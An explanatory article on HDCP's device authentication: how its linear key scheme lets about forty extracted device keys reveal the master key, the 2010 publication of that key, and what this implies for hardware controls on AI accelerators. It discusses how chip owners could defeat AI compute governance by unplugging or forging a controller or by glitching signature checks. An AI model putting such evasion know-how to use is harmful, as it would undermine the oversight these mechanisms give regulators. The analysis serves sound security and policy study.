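# HDCP's device authentication, the loss of its master key, and the implications for AI chip governance

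## How one component authenticates another, and why AI chip governance would use it

In device authentication, one electronic device checks that another is genuine before working with it. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a widely used example that Intel published in 2000, lets a video player or computer check that a display is licensed before sending it protected video. The original version relied on a single master key, a secret table of numbers that became public in 2010. Researchers and officials now discuss similar checks for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Such a chip would work only alongside a second component that monitors or limits it.

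Both uses share an awkward feature. The two components sit in a machine whose owner may want to defeat the check between them.

When one component authenticates another, the attacker can be the device's owner, who has physical access to both components. In online banking, by contrast, the customer and the bank are on the same side, and the attacker is somewhere on the connection between them. A device's owner can open the case, tap the wires, swap a component for a lookalike or disturb a chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, and can keep trying in private for years. The owner need not be a criminal or a foreign state. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get round a mechanism built into a chip, including a company evading a regulation. It also warns that chipmakers do not usually design their commercial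 security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

### Keys, certificates and revocation

Take a printer whose maker wants it to accept only licensed ink cartridges. The owner would like cheaper ink.

In the simplest scheme, a **shared secret**, the maker puts the same secret number in every printer and every licensed cartridge. The printer sends the cartridge a fresh random number (a challenge, or nonce), the cartridge combines it with the secret and returns the result, and the printer does the same calculation and checks that the results match. The nonce stops a copycat from recording one correct answer and replaying it, so it must be long enough never to repeat in practice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes 128-bit nonces for AI chips and calculates that, even after 36 trillion earlier exchanges, the probability that a new nonce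 matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. The scheme's weakness is that every printer and cartridge contains the same secret, so anyone who extracts it from one of them can make cartridges for all the printers.

Public-key cryptography removes half of that problem. Each cartridge gets a **private key**, which stays inside it, and a matching **public key**, which anyone may see. The private key produces a **signature** on a message, and the public key can check that signature but cannot produce one. The cartridge signs the printer's challenge and the printer checks the signature, so the two sides don't need to share a secret. NIST's *Entity Authentication Using Public Key Cryptography*, a US government standard from 1997, specifies exchanges of this kind.

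This solves only half the problem, because the cartridge still contains something worth stealing, even though the printer no longer does. Petrie's off-switch design avoids the other half by keeping the private key far from the chip, with whoever authorises the chip's use. The chip holds only a public key, wired permanently into its circuits. A component that has to prove its own identity on the spot must carry a private key, so that key ends up in the owner's building.

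A valid signature is not enough by itself, because anyone can generate a pair of keys. The printer also needs a reason to accept this particular public key. That reason is a **certificate**, a short statement signed by the printer's maker that the key belongs to a specific licensed cartridge. The printer then has to store only the maker's public key. Certificates can also form a chain, in which the maker's key signs a factory's key and the factory's key signs the cartridges' keys. The key at the top of the chain is the **root key**. A vendor-rooted key is a device key that others accept because it traces back to a root key held by the chip's maker. Someone who steals one cartridge's private key can make any number of copies of that cartridge, but stealing the private half of the root key would let them create new cartridges that printers accept.

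**Revocation** means telling devices to refuse a key that was once valid. If cloned cartridges turn up in shops, the maker can put the stolen identity on a list and have printers reject it. The maker must first notice the theft, then get the list to printers whose owners would rather not receive it. The maker must also sign the list, or anyone could forge one that revokes genuine cartridges. Revoking a root key also revokes all the genuine cartridges below it.

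A maker could also limit the damage from a stolen key by **pairing**, or setting each printer to accept only one particular cartridge and reject all others, even genuine ones. A key stolen from someone else's cartridge would then be useless in that printer. But pairing makes repairs harder, because the printer would also reject a replacement cartridge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for fixed groups of AI chips, where parts fail often enough that operators must be able to swap them.

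Finally, **attestation** is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware (the built-in, low-level software) it runs. A cartridge with a small processor could report its firmware version along with its serial number. In the terms of IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, the cartridge is the Attester and its report is Evidence. A Verifier appraises the Evidence, and the printer, as the Relying Party, acts on the result. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI chips. The device creates a key pair, the public key is shared before any measurements begin, and the device signs each measurement with the private key.

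### What a passed check proves

Authentication in the printer example is one-way, because the cartridge proves itself to the printer but would answer a challenge from any machine. This is enough as long as only the printer has something to protect. In mutual authentication, each side challenges the other. NIST's summary page *Entity Authentication* records that the 1997 standard covers both forms. A cartridge would need mutual authentication if, for example, it held the customer's printing history and should release it only to a real printer. Similarly, a component that supervises an AI chip may need to verify that it is supervising a real chip and not a decoy running harmless computations.

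Neither form of authentication reveals much about how a component behaves. If the owner drills a hole in a licensed cartridge and refills it with cheap ink, it still passes every test above, because the tests check the key, not the ink. Attestation helps, because it can show that the firmware is the approved version, but approved firmware may have bugs, and the cartridge may still have been drilled. An identity check establishes who made the cartridge, but whether the cartridge can be trusted depends on the maker's design, how hard it is to drill, and perhaps a contract.

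### HDCP in outline

Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), the first full specification of HDCP, has three elements: an authentication protocol, encryption of the video, and revocation of compromised devices. The device that sends protected video is the source, and the device that receives it is the sink. Each licensed device carries secret device keys from Digital Content Protection LLC, the Intel subsidiary that acts as licensor. A sink passes authentication by showing, through a short calculation on both sides, that it knows valid keys. The "robustness and compliance rules" in the manufacturer's licence govern what it does with the video afterwards. Revocation already used public-key cryptography, since sources check the licensor's signature on the list of banned devices, but the device keys all came from the master key. The incompatible successor, HDCP 2,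 replaced that arrangement with certificates.

The original HDCP check is better described as one-way than mutual. In Intel's protocol, only the source compares the sink's answer with its own calculation and breaks off if they differ, and the sink has no step at which it rejects the source. Digital Content Protection's glossary likewise describes the transmitter testing the receiver. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a blog post from the week of the leak, instead describes each device verifying the other. That description has some basis, because an unlicensed source would compute the wrong shared secret and its encrypted video would arrive as noise.

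### Why put limits in AI hardware

Most AI computation runs on accelerators, specialised chips that are usually graphics processors (GPUs). O'Gara and colleagues give the standard argument for regulating them: people can copy data and algorithms around the world at no cost, but an accelerator is a physical object, and a handful of companies control its supply. The United States already restricts where firms may sell the best ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after the sale and to detect its diversion through third countries, but do not provide that ability. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are being diverted to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many.

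A limit built into the chip is therefore attractive, because it goes wherever the chip goes. In the CNAS proposal, a security module would block an accelerator from operating unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was up to date. Some proposals for international AI agreements include similar mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds kill switches in four of them and on-chip verification in four.

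Legislators have been less specific. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would make the Commerce Department require chipmakers to do more against smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). But the bill would not require anyone to build an off-switch, because its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also allows periodic on-site audits. Ansari classes hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes.

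A designer could put the limit inside the accelerator or in a controller, a separate component such as a management chip or network card. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give good reasons for considering a controller. They roughly estimate that accelerators with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the start of a manufacturer's work, to replace those without it at the frontier of AI development. A retrofitted controller could arrive sooner. It could also be small and open-source, which matters if a rival government has to inspect it, and someone other than the accelerator's maker could build it.

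The drawback is that if the accelerator runs just as well without the controller, the owner will unplug the controller to escape its limit, however well designed that limit is. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to decouple from the accelerator. They consider sealing both parts in an enclosure that detects tampering, or placing the controller on the path that data must take to reach the accelerator. How well the second option works depends heavily on which path the controller is on. A server's management module is not on the main data path, and a network card is on the route between servers, so a controller there would not affect work that fits inside one server.

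Authentication is a third way to tie the parts together. The accelerator does not compute until it has verified that the controller is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related check between accelerators, in which each chip validates the cryptographic identity of its peers before exchanging data. This approach requires changing the accelerator, since an unmodified one would run without the check. Changing its firmware may be enough, but modern chips load only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. A third party could therefore build the controller on its own, but would need the manufacturer's help to make the accelerator depend on it.

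### The comparison with HDCP

An HDCP source sends video only after it has authenticated the sink, such as a display. A governed accelerator would take the source's role, running computations only after it had authenticated its controller. A forged controller would therefore correspond to a forged display.

| | HDCP | Governed AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the check | Source | Accelerator |
| Has to prove itself | Sink | Controller |
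| What is withheld | Protected video | Computation |
| Typical forgery | Unlicensed device posing as a licensed display | Fake controller that approves everything |
| Secret at the top | Licensor's master key (original version) | Private half of the chipmaker's root key |
| Likely adversary | Owner of the equipment | Owner of the equipment |

The accelerator has the same role in authentication as the video player because it does the checking and holds the thing of value. This may look backwards, since the accelerator is what a government wants to restrain, but that doesn't change its role in authentication.

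The analogy with HDCP might fail in at least three places. HDCP's handshake also produces the key that encrypts the video, so anyone who skips the check and taps the cable gets a scrambled picture. An accelerator's check might only return a yes or no, and Petrie and Aarne describe how a well-timed voltage disturbance can make a chip accept an invalid signature. Locking something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, would be closer to HDCP. But Petrie and Aarne note of a similar lock that a sophisticated attacker would have to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device.

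AI chip governance would also face different adversaries from HDCP's, which were mostly households and makers of unlicensed gadgets. Petrie's main threat is a clandestine project with about a billion dollars to spend, and the more ambitious threat is a state.

The remaining difference makes accelerators easier to protect than films. Once a film escapes, anyone can copy it, but an owner who removes the restrictions on one accelerator has only one unrestricted accelerator. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which allows for some losses. That advantage disappears if someone can use a single stolen secret to forge controllers for every accelerator, as anyone with the HDCP master key could forge displays.

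## How HDCP 1 worked and why forty device keys reveal its master key

Every HDCP 1 device key was a sum of numbers taken from the master key, so anyone who held the master key could forge displays. The designers wanted a simple scheme because a player from one manufacturer had to recognise a television from another without a network connection or help from the owner, and the circuit that did this had to be cheap. Addition met these requirements, but it is also easy to undo. Within eighteen months of the first specification, several researchers had independently noticed that anyone with about forty device keys could calculate the whole master key.

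### How the licensor makes a device key

The licensor gives each device a public identifier, called the key selection vector (KSV), and a secret device key. The KSV is a string of 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are ones, so there are about 138 billion possible KSVs. The device key is a list of 40 numbers, each 56 bits long. A device key works only with its own KSV, and the two together are called a key pair.

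The master key is a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers. To make a source's device key, the licensor adds up the 20 rows that correspond to the 1s in the source's KSV. For a sink, the licensor adds up columns instead. Intel left this procedure out of the specification, but Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that any procedure that makes the handshake work must be equivalent to one that uses a table like this.

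A small version shows why the two sides agree. It uses a 4-by-4 table of numbers below 100 and four-bit KSVs with two ones each. All sums keep only their last two digits (arithmetic modulo 100), so 171 becomes 71.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 14 | 15 | 92 |
| Row 2 | 65 | 35 | 89 | 79 |
| Row 3 | 32 | 38 | 46 | 26 |
| Row 4 | 43 | 38 | 32 | 79 |

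A source with the KSV 1100 has the device key (68, 49, 4, 71), which is the sum of rows 1 and 2. A sink with the KSV 0101 has the device key (6, 14, 64, 17), which is the sum of columns 2 and 4. The two devices swap KSVs when they connect. The sink's KSV has ones in positions 2 and 4, so the source adds the second and fourth numbers of its device key and gets 49 + 71 = 120, which is 20 modulo 100. The source's KSV has ones in positions 1 and 2, so the sink adds the first and second numbers of its device key and also gets 6 + 14 = 20.

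They agree because both devices added the same four numbers from the table, where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 4 (14, 92, 35 and 79). The licensor did half of each sum in the factory, adding rows for the source and columns for the sink, and each device did the other half when the two connected. An eavesdropper who sees both KSVs learns which four numbers were added, but not their values.

The real system does the same with 400 numbers from the table, adding them modulo 2⁵⁶. If M is the table, s is the source's KSV and t is the sink's, then the source's device key is sM and the sink's is Mt. The source computes (sM)t and the sink computes s(Mt), which are the same number.

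### The handshake

In the first version of HDCP, which Intel wrote for the DVI video cable, a connection begins like this:

1. The source sends its KSV and a 64-bit pseudo-random number, the nonce. The sink returns its own KSV, along with one bit that marks whether it is a repeater (a device, such as a home-cinema amplifier, that passes the video on to other displays).
2. The source counts the ones and zeros in the sink's KSV and stops unless there are 20 of each. It also looks for the KSV on its revocation list, and must finish looking before it treats the sink as authenticated.
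3. Each side adds up the 20 numbers in its device key that the other side's KSV selects. If both have genuine keys, they now share a 56-bit secret.
4. Each side feeds the shared secret, the nonce and the repeater bit into a cipher that Intel designed for HDCP. Out come a 56-bit session key, a 64-bit value for later use and a 16-bit response.
5. The source reads the sink's response, which must be ready within 100 milliseconds, and compares it with its own. If they match, it starts encrypting.

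The response is only 16 bits long, so a sink with no valid key that answers at random will match about once in 65,536 attempts. Intel allowed for this by having the source repeat the check. Both sides compute a new response every 128 frames, and the source reads the sink's about every two seconds. If the responses don't match, the source treats the connection as unauthenticated. Even a correct guess doesn't help much, because the sink still lacks the key needed to decrypt the video.

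For every pixel, the HDCP 1 cipher produces 24 pseudo-random bits, eight each for red, green and blue. The source flips each bit of the pixel's colour values where the matching cipher bit is a one, and the sink generates the same cipher bits to flip them back. Both sides change the key for each frame.

The source can't directly check devices connected through a repeater. The repeater therefore carries out its own handshake with each device attached to it and passes their KSVs up to the source, which compares the whole list with its revocation list. The repeater also sends a hash (a short fingerprint) of the list, computed with a secret value from its handshake with the source, so that someone tampering with the cable can't delete a KSV undetected. A single source can support up to seven levels of repeaters and 128 devices.

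### Only the source checks

Intel's state diagrams show that only the source checks the other device. In the sink's diagram, the sink starts the computation when it receives the source's KSV and enters the state Intel labels "Authenticated" as soon as it finishes. The sink compares no values, and Intel doesn't ask it to count the ones in the source's KSV or look for that KSV on a revocation list. In a 2003 draft of version 1.1, Intel and the licensor stated that sinks authenticate themselves to the source above them and that the licensor revokes sinks.

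A display therefore does not refuse an unlicensed source, though the source's picture appears as noise. Leaving out that check is sensible for protecting films, since accepting a picture from an unknown source does the display no harm.

In *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP*, Irwin (2001) pointed out a weakness in HDCP 1's authentication. The sink contributes no random number of its own, so nothing on its side changes from one session to the next. Someone who records everything a source sends can play the recording back to the same sink months later, and the sink will decrypt it as if the source were there. The recording works only with that one sink, which limits its use for piracy.

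The source's random number also had a weakness. It came from the HDCP cipher, which starts running when the source powers on, and Irwin argued that an owner who controlled the timing precisely could make the source generate the same number twice. The source would then encrypt two different pictures with the same stream of bits. If one was plain black, comparing the two recordings would reveal the other. Irwin did not report trying this, but the reasoning is sound.

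### How revocation lists reach a source

HDCP 1 devices could not rely on a network connection, so the list of revoked KSVs came with the content, in a package Intel calls a system renewability message. A source had to check this message whenever one was available. Verkuil's *HDCP for HDMI Receivers* gives the example of a list on a Blu-ray disc. Westerkamp, of the electronics company Thomson, describes broadcasters transmitting the list to the set-top box, which stores it. The source verified the licensor's signature on the list with DSA, an ordinary public-key algorithm, and treated a bad signature as a failed authentication. The licensor later changed the message. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Specification 1.2*, a summary of that version's changes, includes a new proposal for it.

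This is a good way to deliver the list to owners who would rather not have it, because the update comes with the new films they want to watch. A player that only plays old discs never receives new revocations, but no new films can leak from it either.

Crosby and colleagues report that the licence allowed the licensor to revoke a KSV if its device key had leaked or if the US National Security Agency requested it.

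All of this rests on an assumption that is false in HDCP 1. Intel's specification states that the loss of one device key does not affect the others, because every sink has a different key. If that were true, and someone extracted a television's key and sold copies, the licensor could end the damage by revoking that television's KSV.

### The gate budget and Blom's scheme

Standard public-key cryptography had existed for more than twenty years, but HDCP's designers used addition instead. When Crosby and colleagues asked why, the designers said that HDCP had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a digital circuit. An off-the-shelf circuit for RSA, the best-known public-key system, took 18,000 gates alone, though the researchers thought smaller keys would shrink it considerably. Adding 3,000 gates for a standard cipher and a generous 9,000 for HDCP's control logic, they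 estimated that a secure design would take just under 30,000 gates, about three times the limit. They conceded that building a secure system within 10,000 gates was still a challenge.

The extra 20,000 gates would have been negligible in a computer. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a blog post from 2006, notes that a leading processor of 2001 had tens of millions. Adding them to a display was probably harder to justify. A source already had to verify public-key signatures on revocation lists, which a computer or player can do in software, but a plain display never has to verify a signature.

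The same post names a standard technique that the designers could have used, Diffie–Hellman key agreement. As in the HDCP handshake, each device combines its own private value with the other's public value, and both get the same secret. But the devices combine the values by raising numbers to powers instead of adding, and nobody knows a practical way to solve the resulting equations. From this similarity, the post infers that the designers wanted Diffie–Hellman but couldn't afford it. A later post in the series, Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, suggests that they deliberately chose the weaker scheme, though it notes that there is no definite proof. Diffie–Hellman alone would not have been enough, because anyone can generate a valid pair of values. The licensor would also have had to sign each device's public value, and every source would have had to check the signature.

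In HDCP, the KSV serves as the public key, and the scheme needs no signatures because nobody can compute the device key for a given KSV without the master key. Rolf Blom, a Swedish cryptographer, had already presented a very similar scheme at conferences in 1982 and 1984, as an alternative to the public-key systems then emerging. Intel and the licensor pointed Crosby and colleagues to Blom's work, so both knew of it by late 2001.

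Blom saw from the start that users could pool their secrets to break the scheme. The more numbers each user stores, the more users have to collude, and Blom worked out how to get the most resistance to collusion from a given amount of storage. HDCP meets that theoretical optimum. Each device stores 40 numbers, so breaking the system takes 40 suitable device keys.

Even the optimum takes too much storage to protect against large numbers of extracted keys. HDCP's 40 numbers take up 280 bytes. To withstand a million extracted keys, each device would have to store more than a million numbers, or about 7 megabytes, in a chip that had no room for RSA. Blom's scheme might suit an office network in which a few dozen colleagues are unlikely to conspire, but HDCP's secret keys were in millions of homes, where one determined person could buy forty displays, and manufacturers received them by the thousand.

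### Four keys break the small system

In the 4-by-4 example, suppose someone has extracted the device keys of three sources and wants a fourth.

| Source's KSV | Rows the licensor added | Device key |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 and 2 | (68, 49, 4, 71) |
| 0011 | 3 and 4 | (75, 76, 78, 5) |
| 1010 | 1 and 3 | (35, 52, 61, 18) |
| 0101 | 2 and 4 | Not extracted |

The KSVs satisfy 1100 + 0011 = 1010 + 0101, since both sides equal 1111. The corresponding device keys satisfy the same relation, since both sides add up all four rows of the table. The attacker can therefore add the first two device keys and subtract the third to get the device key for 0101, which is (8, 73, 21, 58). The licensor would get the same key by adding rows 2 and 4, but the attacker does it without ever seeing the table.

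The forged source passes the handshake with the sink from before, whose KSV is also 0101 and whose device key is (6, 14, 64, 17). The source adds the second and fourth numbers of its own key, 73 + 58, and gets 31 modulo 100. The sink adds 14 + 17 and also gets 31.

A pirate would rather forge a sink, because a sink receives the film. Source keys are good for that too, once the attacker has one more that adds something new. Say it is the key for 0110, which is (97, 73, 35, 5). The attacker picks a KSV for the forged sink, for example 0101, and calls its unknown device key (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). Each of the four extracted source keys shows what that source would compute on meeting this sink, and the sink has to get the same answer:

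- Source 1100 would get 49 + 71, so x₁ + x₂ = 20.
- Source 0011 would get 76 + 5, so x₃ + x₄ = 81.
- Source 1010 would get 52 + 18, so x₁ + x₃ = 70.
- Source 0110 would get 73 + 5, so x₂ + x₃ = 78.

These four equations in four unknowns can be solved with school algebra. Adding the first and third and subtracting the fourth gives 2x₁ = 12. Modulo 100 this has two solutions, 6 and 56, because twice 56 is 112. The first leads to (6, 14, 64, 17), the licensor's own key for this sink. The second leads to (56, 64, 14, 67), which works just as well. Each of its numbers is off by 50, but a source's KSV always selects two of them, so the differences add up to 100, which is 0 modulo 100.

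At full size, too, an attacker can't determine the exact numbers in the licensor's table but can build one that works identically in every handshake. Irwin, who worked on the problem independently, thought this ambiguity would force an attacker to guess a few bits of each key. Crosby and colleagues showed that an attacker with the right set of keys doesn't need to guess.

If the attacker had extracted 0101 instead of 0110 as the fourth key, the equations would have had no unique solution, because that key follows from the other three and adds no information. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) originally had the same problem in its own four-device example of the attack. A reader soon noticed, and the author changed one of the devices. In the small system, three of the fifteen ways to choose four of the six possible KSVs fail like this.

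### Forty keys break the real one

In the real system, an attacker needs 40 key pairs whose KSVs **span** the space, meaning that every valid KSV can be made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of those 40, modulo 2⁵⁶. Combining the 40 device keys in the same way gives the device key for that KSV. Crosby and colleagues calculated that, with 40 such pairs, an ordinary desktop computer of 2001 could recover a working master key in a few seconds.

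Forty randomly chosen devices may include redundant ones, so the researchers generated 10,000 random sets of KSVs of each size and counted how many sets contained 40 KSVs that span the space.

| Key pairs collected | Probability that they suffice |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.295 |
| 42 | 0.773 |
| 44 | 0.940 |
| 46 | 0.982 |
| 48 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 |

Each extra key pair roughly halves the remaining chance of failure, and the attacker needs about 42 on average. Irwin estimated 73 from a sample of 1,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since it closely matches the theory of random bit strings. The difference hardly matters in practice, because 73 televisions are not much harder to get than 42.

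A sink gives its KSV to anyone who requests it, so attackers can check whether a set of devices will be enough to reveal the master key before they extract any secrets.

Crosby and colleagues showed from the published handshake alone that the licensor could not have escaped the attack by making device keys in some cleverer, secret way. Each device computes the shared secret by adding up numbers that the other side's KSV selects. If one KSV is the sum of two others, then any partner's result for it is the sum of the partner's results for those two. A device key that matches those results has to behave like the sum of the two device keys. The rule that turns KSVs into device keys is therefore linear, and a linear rule that turns 40 numbers into 40 numbers is always a 40-by-40 table. The licensor could keep the table's contents secret, but the same attack would work on any table.

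### Why revocation and signatures don't help

Revocation cannot stop an attacker who can make new device keys, because each forged sink can have a fresh KSV, chosen from the 138 billion possible ones, that has never appeared on a revocation list. Revoking the devices that the attacker originally opened stops their keys from passing a handshake, but the attacker can still use those keys in the equations that reveal the master key. Irwin called the revocation list "virtually useless" for this reason.

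An attacker can forge some keys with fewer than forty stolen ones. *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001) estimates that each additional independent key roughly doubles the number of keys an attacker can forge. To block the forgeries, the licensor would have to revoke every KSV that can be made by combining the stolen ones. In the small example, if the keys for sinks 1100, 0011 and 1010 were stolen, the licensor would also have to revoke sink 0101, whose owner may have done nothing wrong. One of Crosby's suggested repairs was to issue no more than 39 KSVs in total, which would be secure but far too few for the electronics industry.

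A forged sink might not need a KSV of its own. The source doesn't have to check that the sink's KSV differs from its own, so the sink could send back the KSV it just received and compute the matching device key. To block this, the licensor would have to revoke the source's own KSV. Crosby and colleagues called the trick parroting and noted that it works only if the licensor uses the same rule for sources and sinks, which they had assumed to simplify the explanation. It would fail in the example above, which uses rows for sources and columns for sinks. In the workshop talk presenting their paper, they described an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the forged sink sits between the source and a genuine display and uses the display's KSV.

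The licensor could sign every KSV so that sources could reject any it had not issued. This would stop attackers from inventing new identities, but Crosby and colleagues concluded that it "accomplishes very little". An attacker with the master key can request the KSV and signature of any genuine display, compute its device key, and make a copy that sources can't distinguish from the original. The licensor can revoke the copy only by revoking the genuine display too, and the attacker can then copy another. Signing also doesn't stop eavesdroppers who have the master key, because they don't need to forge an identity. They can read the two KSVs off the cable, compute the device keys and decrypt the film.

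In the previous section's printer example, the maker's signature was useful because nobody could work out a cartridge's private key from other cartridges' keys. Signing HDCP's KSVs would show that they were authentic, but anyone who had extracted the keys from forty other devices could still work out the secret that is supposed to prove a device's identity.

Longer device keys would only increase the number of devices an attacker needs, to about 400 if each key had 400 numbers instead of 40. The licensor could also issue KSVs from a restricted set, which would make it harder to find new KSVs that fit the pattern and still contain twenty 1s. But with only 40 dimensions, a computer can search all the candidates, and an attacker can copy existing displays without new KSVs.

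### Who found the flaw

Crosby posted the first public note on 9 May 2001, fifteen months after the specification came out, and acknowledged in it that the analysis might contain a stupid mistake. Irwin found the same weakness that summer by a different method that did not require opening any hardware. The secret that two devices share is only 56 bits long, and computers had already found keys of that length by trying every possibility. Someone who did this for 40 sources, each connected in turn to 40 sinks, could reconstruct everything. This would take 1,600 very long searches, so Irwin did not expect the system to be broken on the day of its release, but thought it could become useless in as little as a few years.

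Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced in August that HDCP was "fatally flawed" but refused to explain why. In *Censorship in action* (Ferguson, 2001), he wrote that he feared prosecution or a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law against circumventing copy protection, although Intel had made no threat. He did estimate that an experienced person with four computers and 50 displays could recover the master key in about two weeks. Crosby and colleagues' table also reaches 0.999 at 50, which is consistent with Ferguson's estimate.

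By the time the joint paper appeared in November 2001, Crosby knew of at least four independent discoveries of the flaw, and described the analysis as a twenty-minute application of forty-year-old mathematics. The number and speed of these discoveries suggest that the flaw was easy to find. They also support publishing specifications, a benefit Irwin acknowledged in thanking Intel for letting outsiders read this one. The warnings came early enough to act on, since few people yet owned an HDCP device.

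Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning the system. Ferguson predicted that the industry would build HDCP into every device and that someone would then publish the master key. The industry went ahead with HDCP. In 2006 Princeton CITP found no sign that the research had changed Hollywood's plans, and called the publication of the key "virtually certain" within a few years. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) lists four versions of HDCP 1 after the original, the last from July 2009. These versions kept the secret table, and its contents appeared online in 2010.

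## How the master key was obtained in 2010 and what it was used for

On 13 September 2010, someone posted a 40-by-40 table of numbers on Pastebin, a website where anyone can share text anonymously. The author labelled it "HDCP master key", asked readers to copy the text elsewhere, and explained in a few sentences how to make device keys from the table, but did not say where the numbers came from.

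### Intel's confirmation

Links to the table spread on Twitter, and by Tuesday reporters were asking whether it was real. Scott Crosby, who had published the first warning in 2001, could not tell but would not have been surprised if it was. *HDCP Master Key Confirmed; Blu-ray Content Vulnerable* (2010), a news report from that week, quotes his email.

Intel could easily test the table by making new device keys from it and checking whether they produced the same shared secrets as genuine keys. On 16 September, it confirmed that they did. "We can use it to generate valid device keys," a spokesperson told CNET, in a statement that TechSpot repeated.

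This test shows that the table works, but not where it came from. Prince (2010), in *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure*, reported that Intel was still investigating "how it might have been obtained, how someone might have determined it", according to its spokesman Tom Waldrop. Infosecurity Magazine asked in *Intel investigates how anti-piracy HDCP protocol was exposed* whether the key had been leaked or cracked. Journalists and bloggers used both words. Schneier (2010) used "cracked" in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, while The Register (2011) was still writing "leaked" a year later.

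The two words describe different failures. Better security and more careful hiring at the licensor might have stopped an insider from copying the master key, but even perfect protection of the licensor's copy would not have stopped an outsider from calculating the key from device keys. An employee at any manufacturer could also have passed a batch of device keys to someone else, who then did the calculation.

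### The account from 2024

Fourteen years later, two people said they had calculated the master key. They gave a talk on 28 December 2024 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany, under the names they use there. According to *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), the work began with a firmware update that happened to contain an HDCP key pair. They found more updates with the same mistake, which gave them "seven or eight or nine" key pairs, but they needed at least forty.

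The group considered getting many Mac laptops, but could not easily extract the keys from them. Wanda was studying Nvidia's graphics chips for nouveau, a project that writes open-source drivers for them, and had come across the processor that handled their HDCP keys. Flaws in this processor allowed the group to recover the device key from any card with a particular low-end chip. A colleague known as Bushing ordered about 45 of these cards from the online retailer Newegg. After extracting the keys, the group returned the cards and made a profit, because Newegg refunded the current price, which was evidently higher than what they had paid.

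Once they had the keys, they solved the equations described in the previous section and looked for a way to publish the resulting table anonymously. WikiLeaks turned them down because the material didn't really fit its mission, and it later appeared on Pastebin.

This account comes from the participants themselves, long after the event, and the fame of the break gave them a reason to claim it. But it fits the mathematics well. By Crosby and colleagues' figures, 45 random key pairs would suffice to recover the master key more than 94% of the time, so the cards would very probably have been enough even without the firmware keys. The speakers also give the size of the stored HDCP key as 285 bytes, exactly the size of forty 56-bit numbers and one 40-bit KSV.

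Their description of the solution also fits. Like the small example in the previous section, the full-size equations have many solutions that work equally well. Suppose someone adds 2⁵⁴ to all forty numbers in one column. A source's device key is the sum of twenty rows, so its number for that column goes up by 20 × 2⁵⁴, or 5 × 2⁵⁶. That is zero modulo 2⁵⁶, so the source's device key doesn't change. The sinks' keys may change, but every handshake still works. Adding 2⁵⁴ two or three times also works, so there are four versions of each column and 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, versions of the table. Similar changes to the rows give many more.

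The speakers therefore had to choose one of these tables. They worried that a careless choice might reveal which devices their keys had come from, so they filled the undetermined parts with random numbers.

This gives the licensor, which has the original table, a way to check the speakers' account. If the published table matched the original in every number, it would almost certainly be a leaked copy. If the two differed only in ways that don't affect the handshake, the speakers' account would be much more likely, though someone with a stolen copy could have scrambled it that way to hide the theft. Waldrop told reporters only that the published table worked. The speakers might be able to provide better evidence. Their slides show that they started the random number generator from a fixed value, 42. If that is not a joke, running the same program on the same device keys would reproduce the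 published table exactly.

segher's record also makes the story more believable. The Chaos Communication Congress' *segher*, a speaker biography, credits segher with spotting the mistake that exposed the private keys of Sony's PlayStation 3, which the same conference heard about in December 2010, three months after the HDCP posting. And anyone with one of the old Nvidia cards can test what the speakers say about its security processor, although a successful test would show only that the method works, not that they used it in 2010.

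"Leak" is therefore probably the wrong word for what happened to the master key. It better describes what happened to the first few device keys, which the manufacturers had put in files that anyone could download.

### What failed in the graphics cards

Nvidia had taken more care than the makers of those firmware updates. Its cards stored the HDCP key as 285 bytes of encrypted data in a small memory chip next to the GPU. (Motherboards with built-in graphics stored it in the flash memory that holds their start-up firmware.) Each time the computer started, a security processor inside the GPU decrypted the key and sent it over a dedicated connection to the circuits that drive the display. The secrets needed for decryption were in the GPU, and only code signed by Nvidia was supposed to have access to them, so an owner could not get the usable key just by copying the contents of the memory chip.

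According to segher and Wanda, the security processor had 63 built-in secrets, which were the same in every GPU. Nvidia had fixed them in the chip's circuitry, so it could not change them after manufacture. Anyone who recovers the secrets from one card has them for all the others, as with the shared secret in the printers described in the first section.

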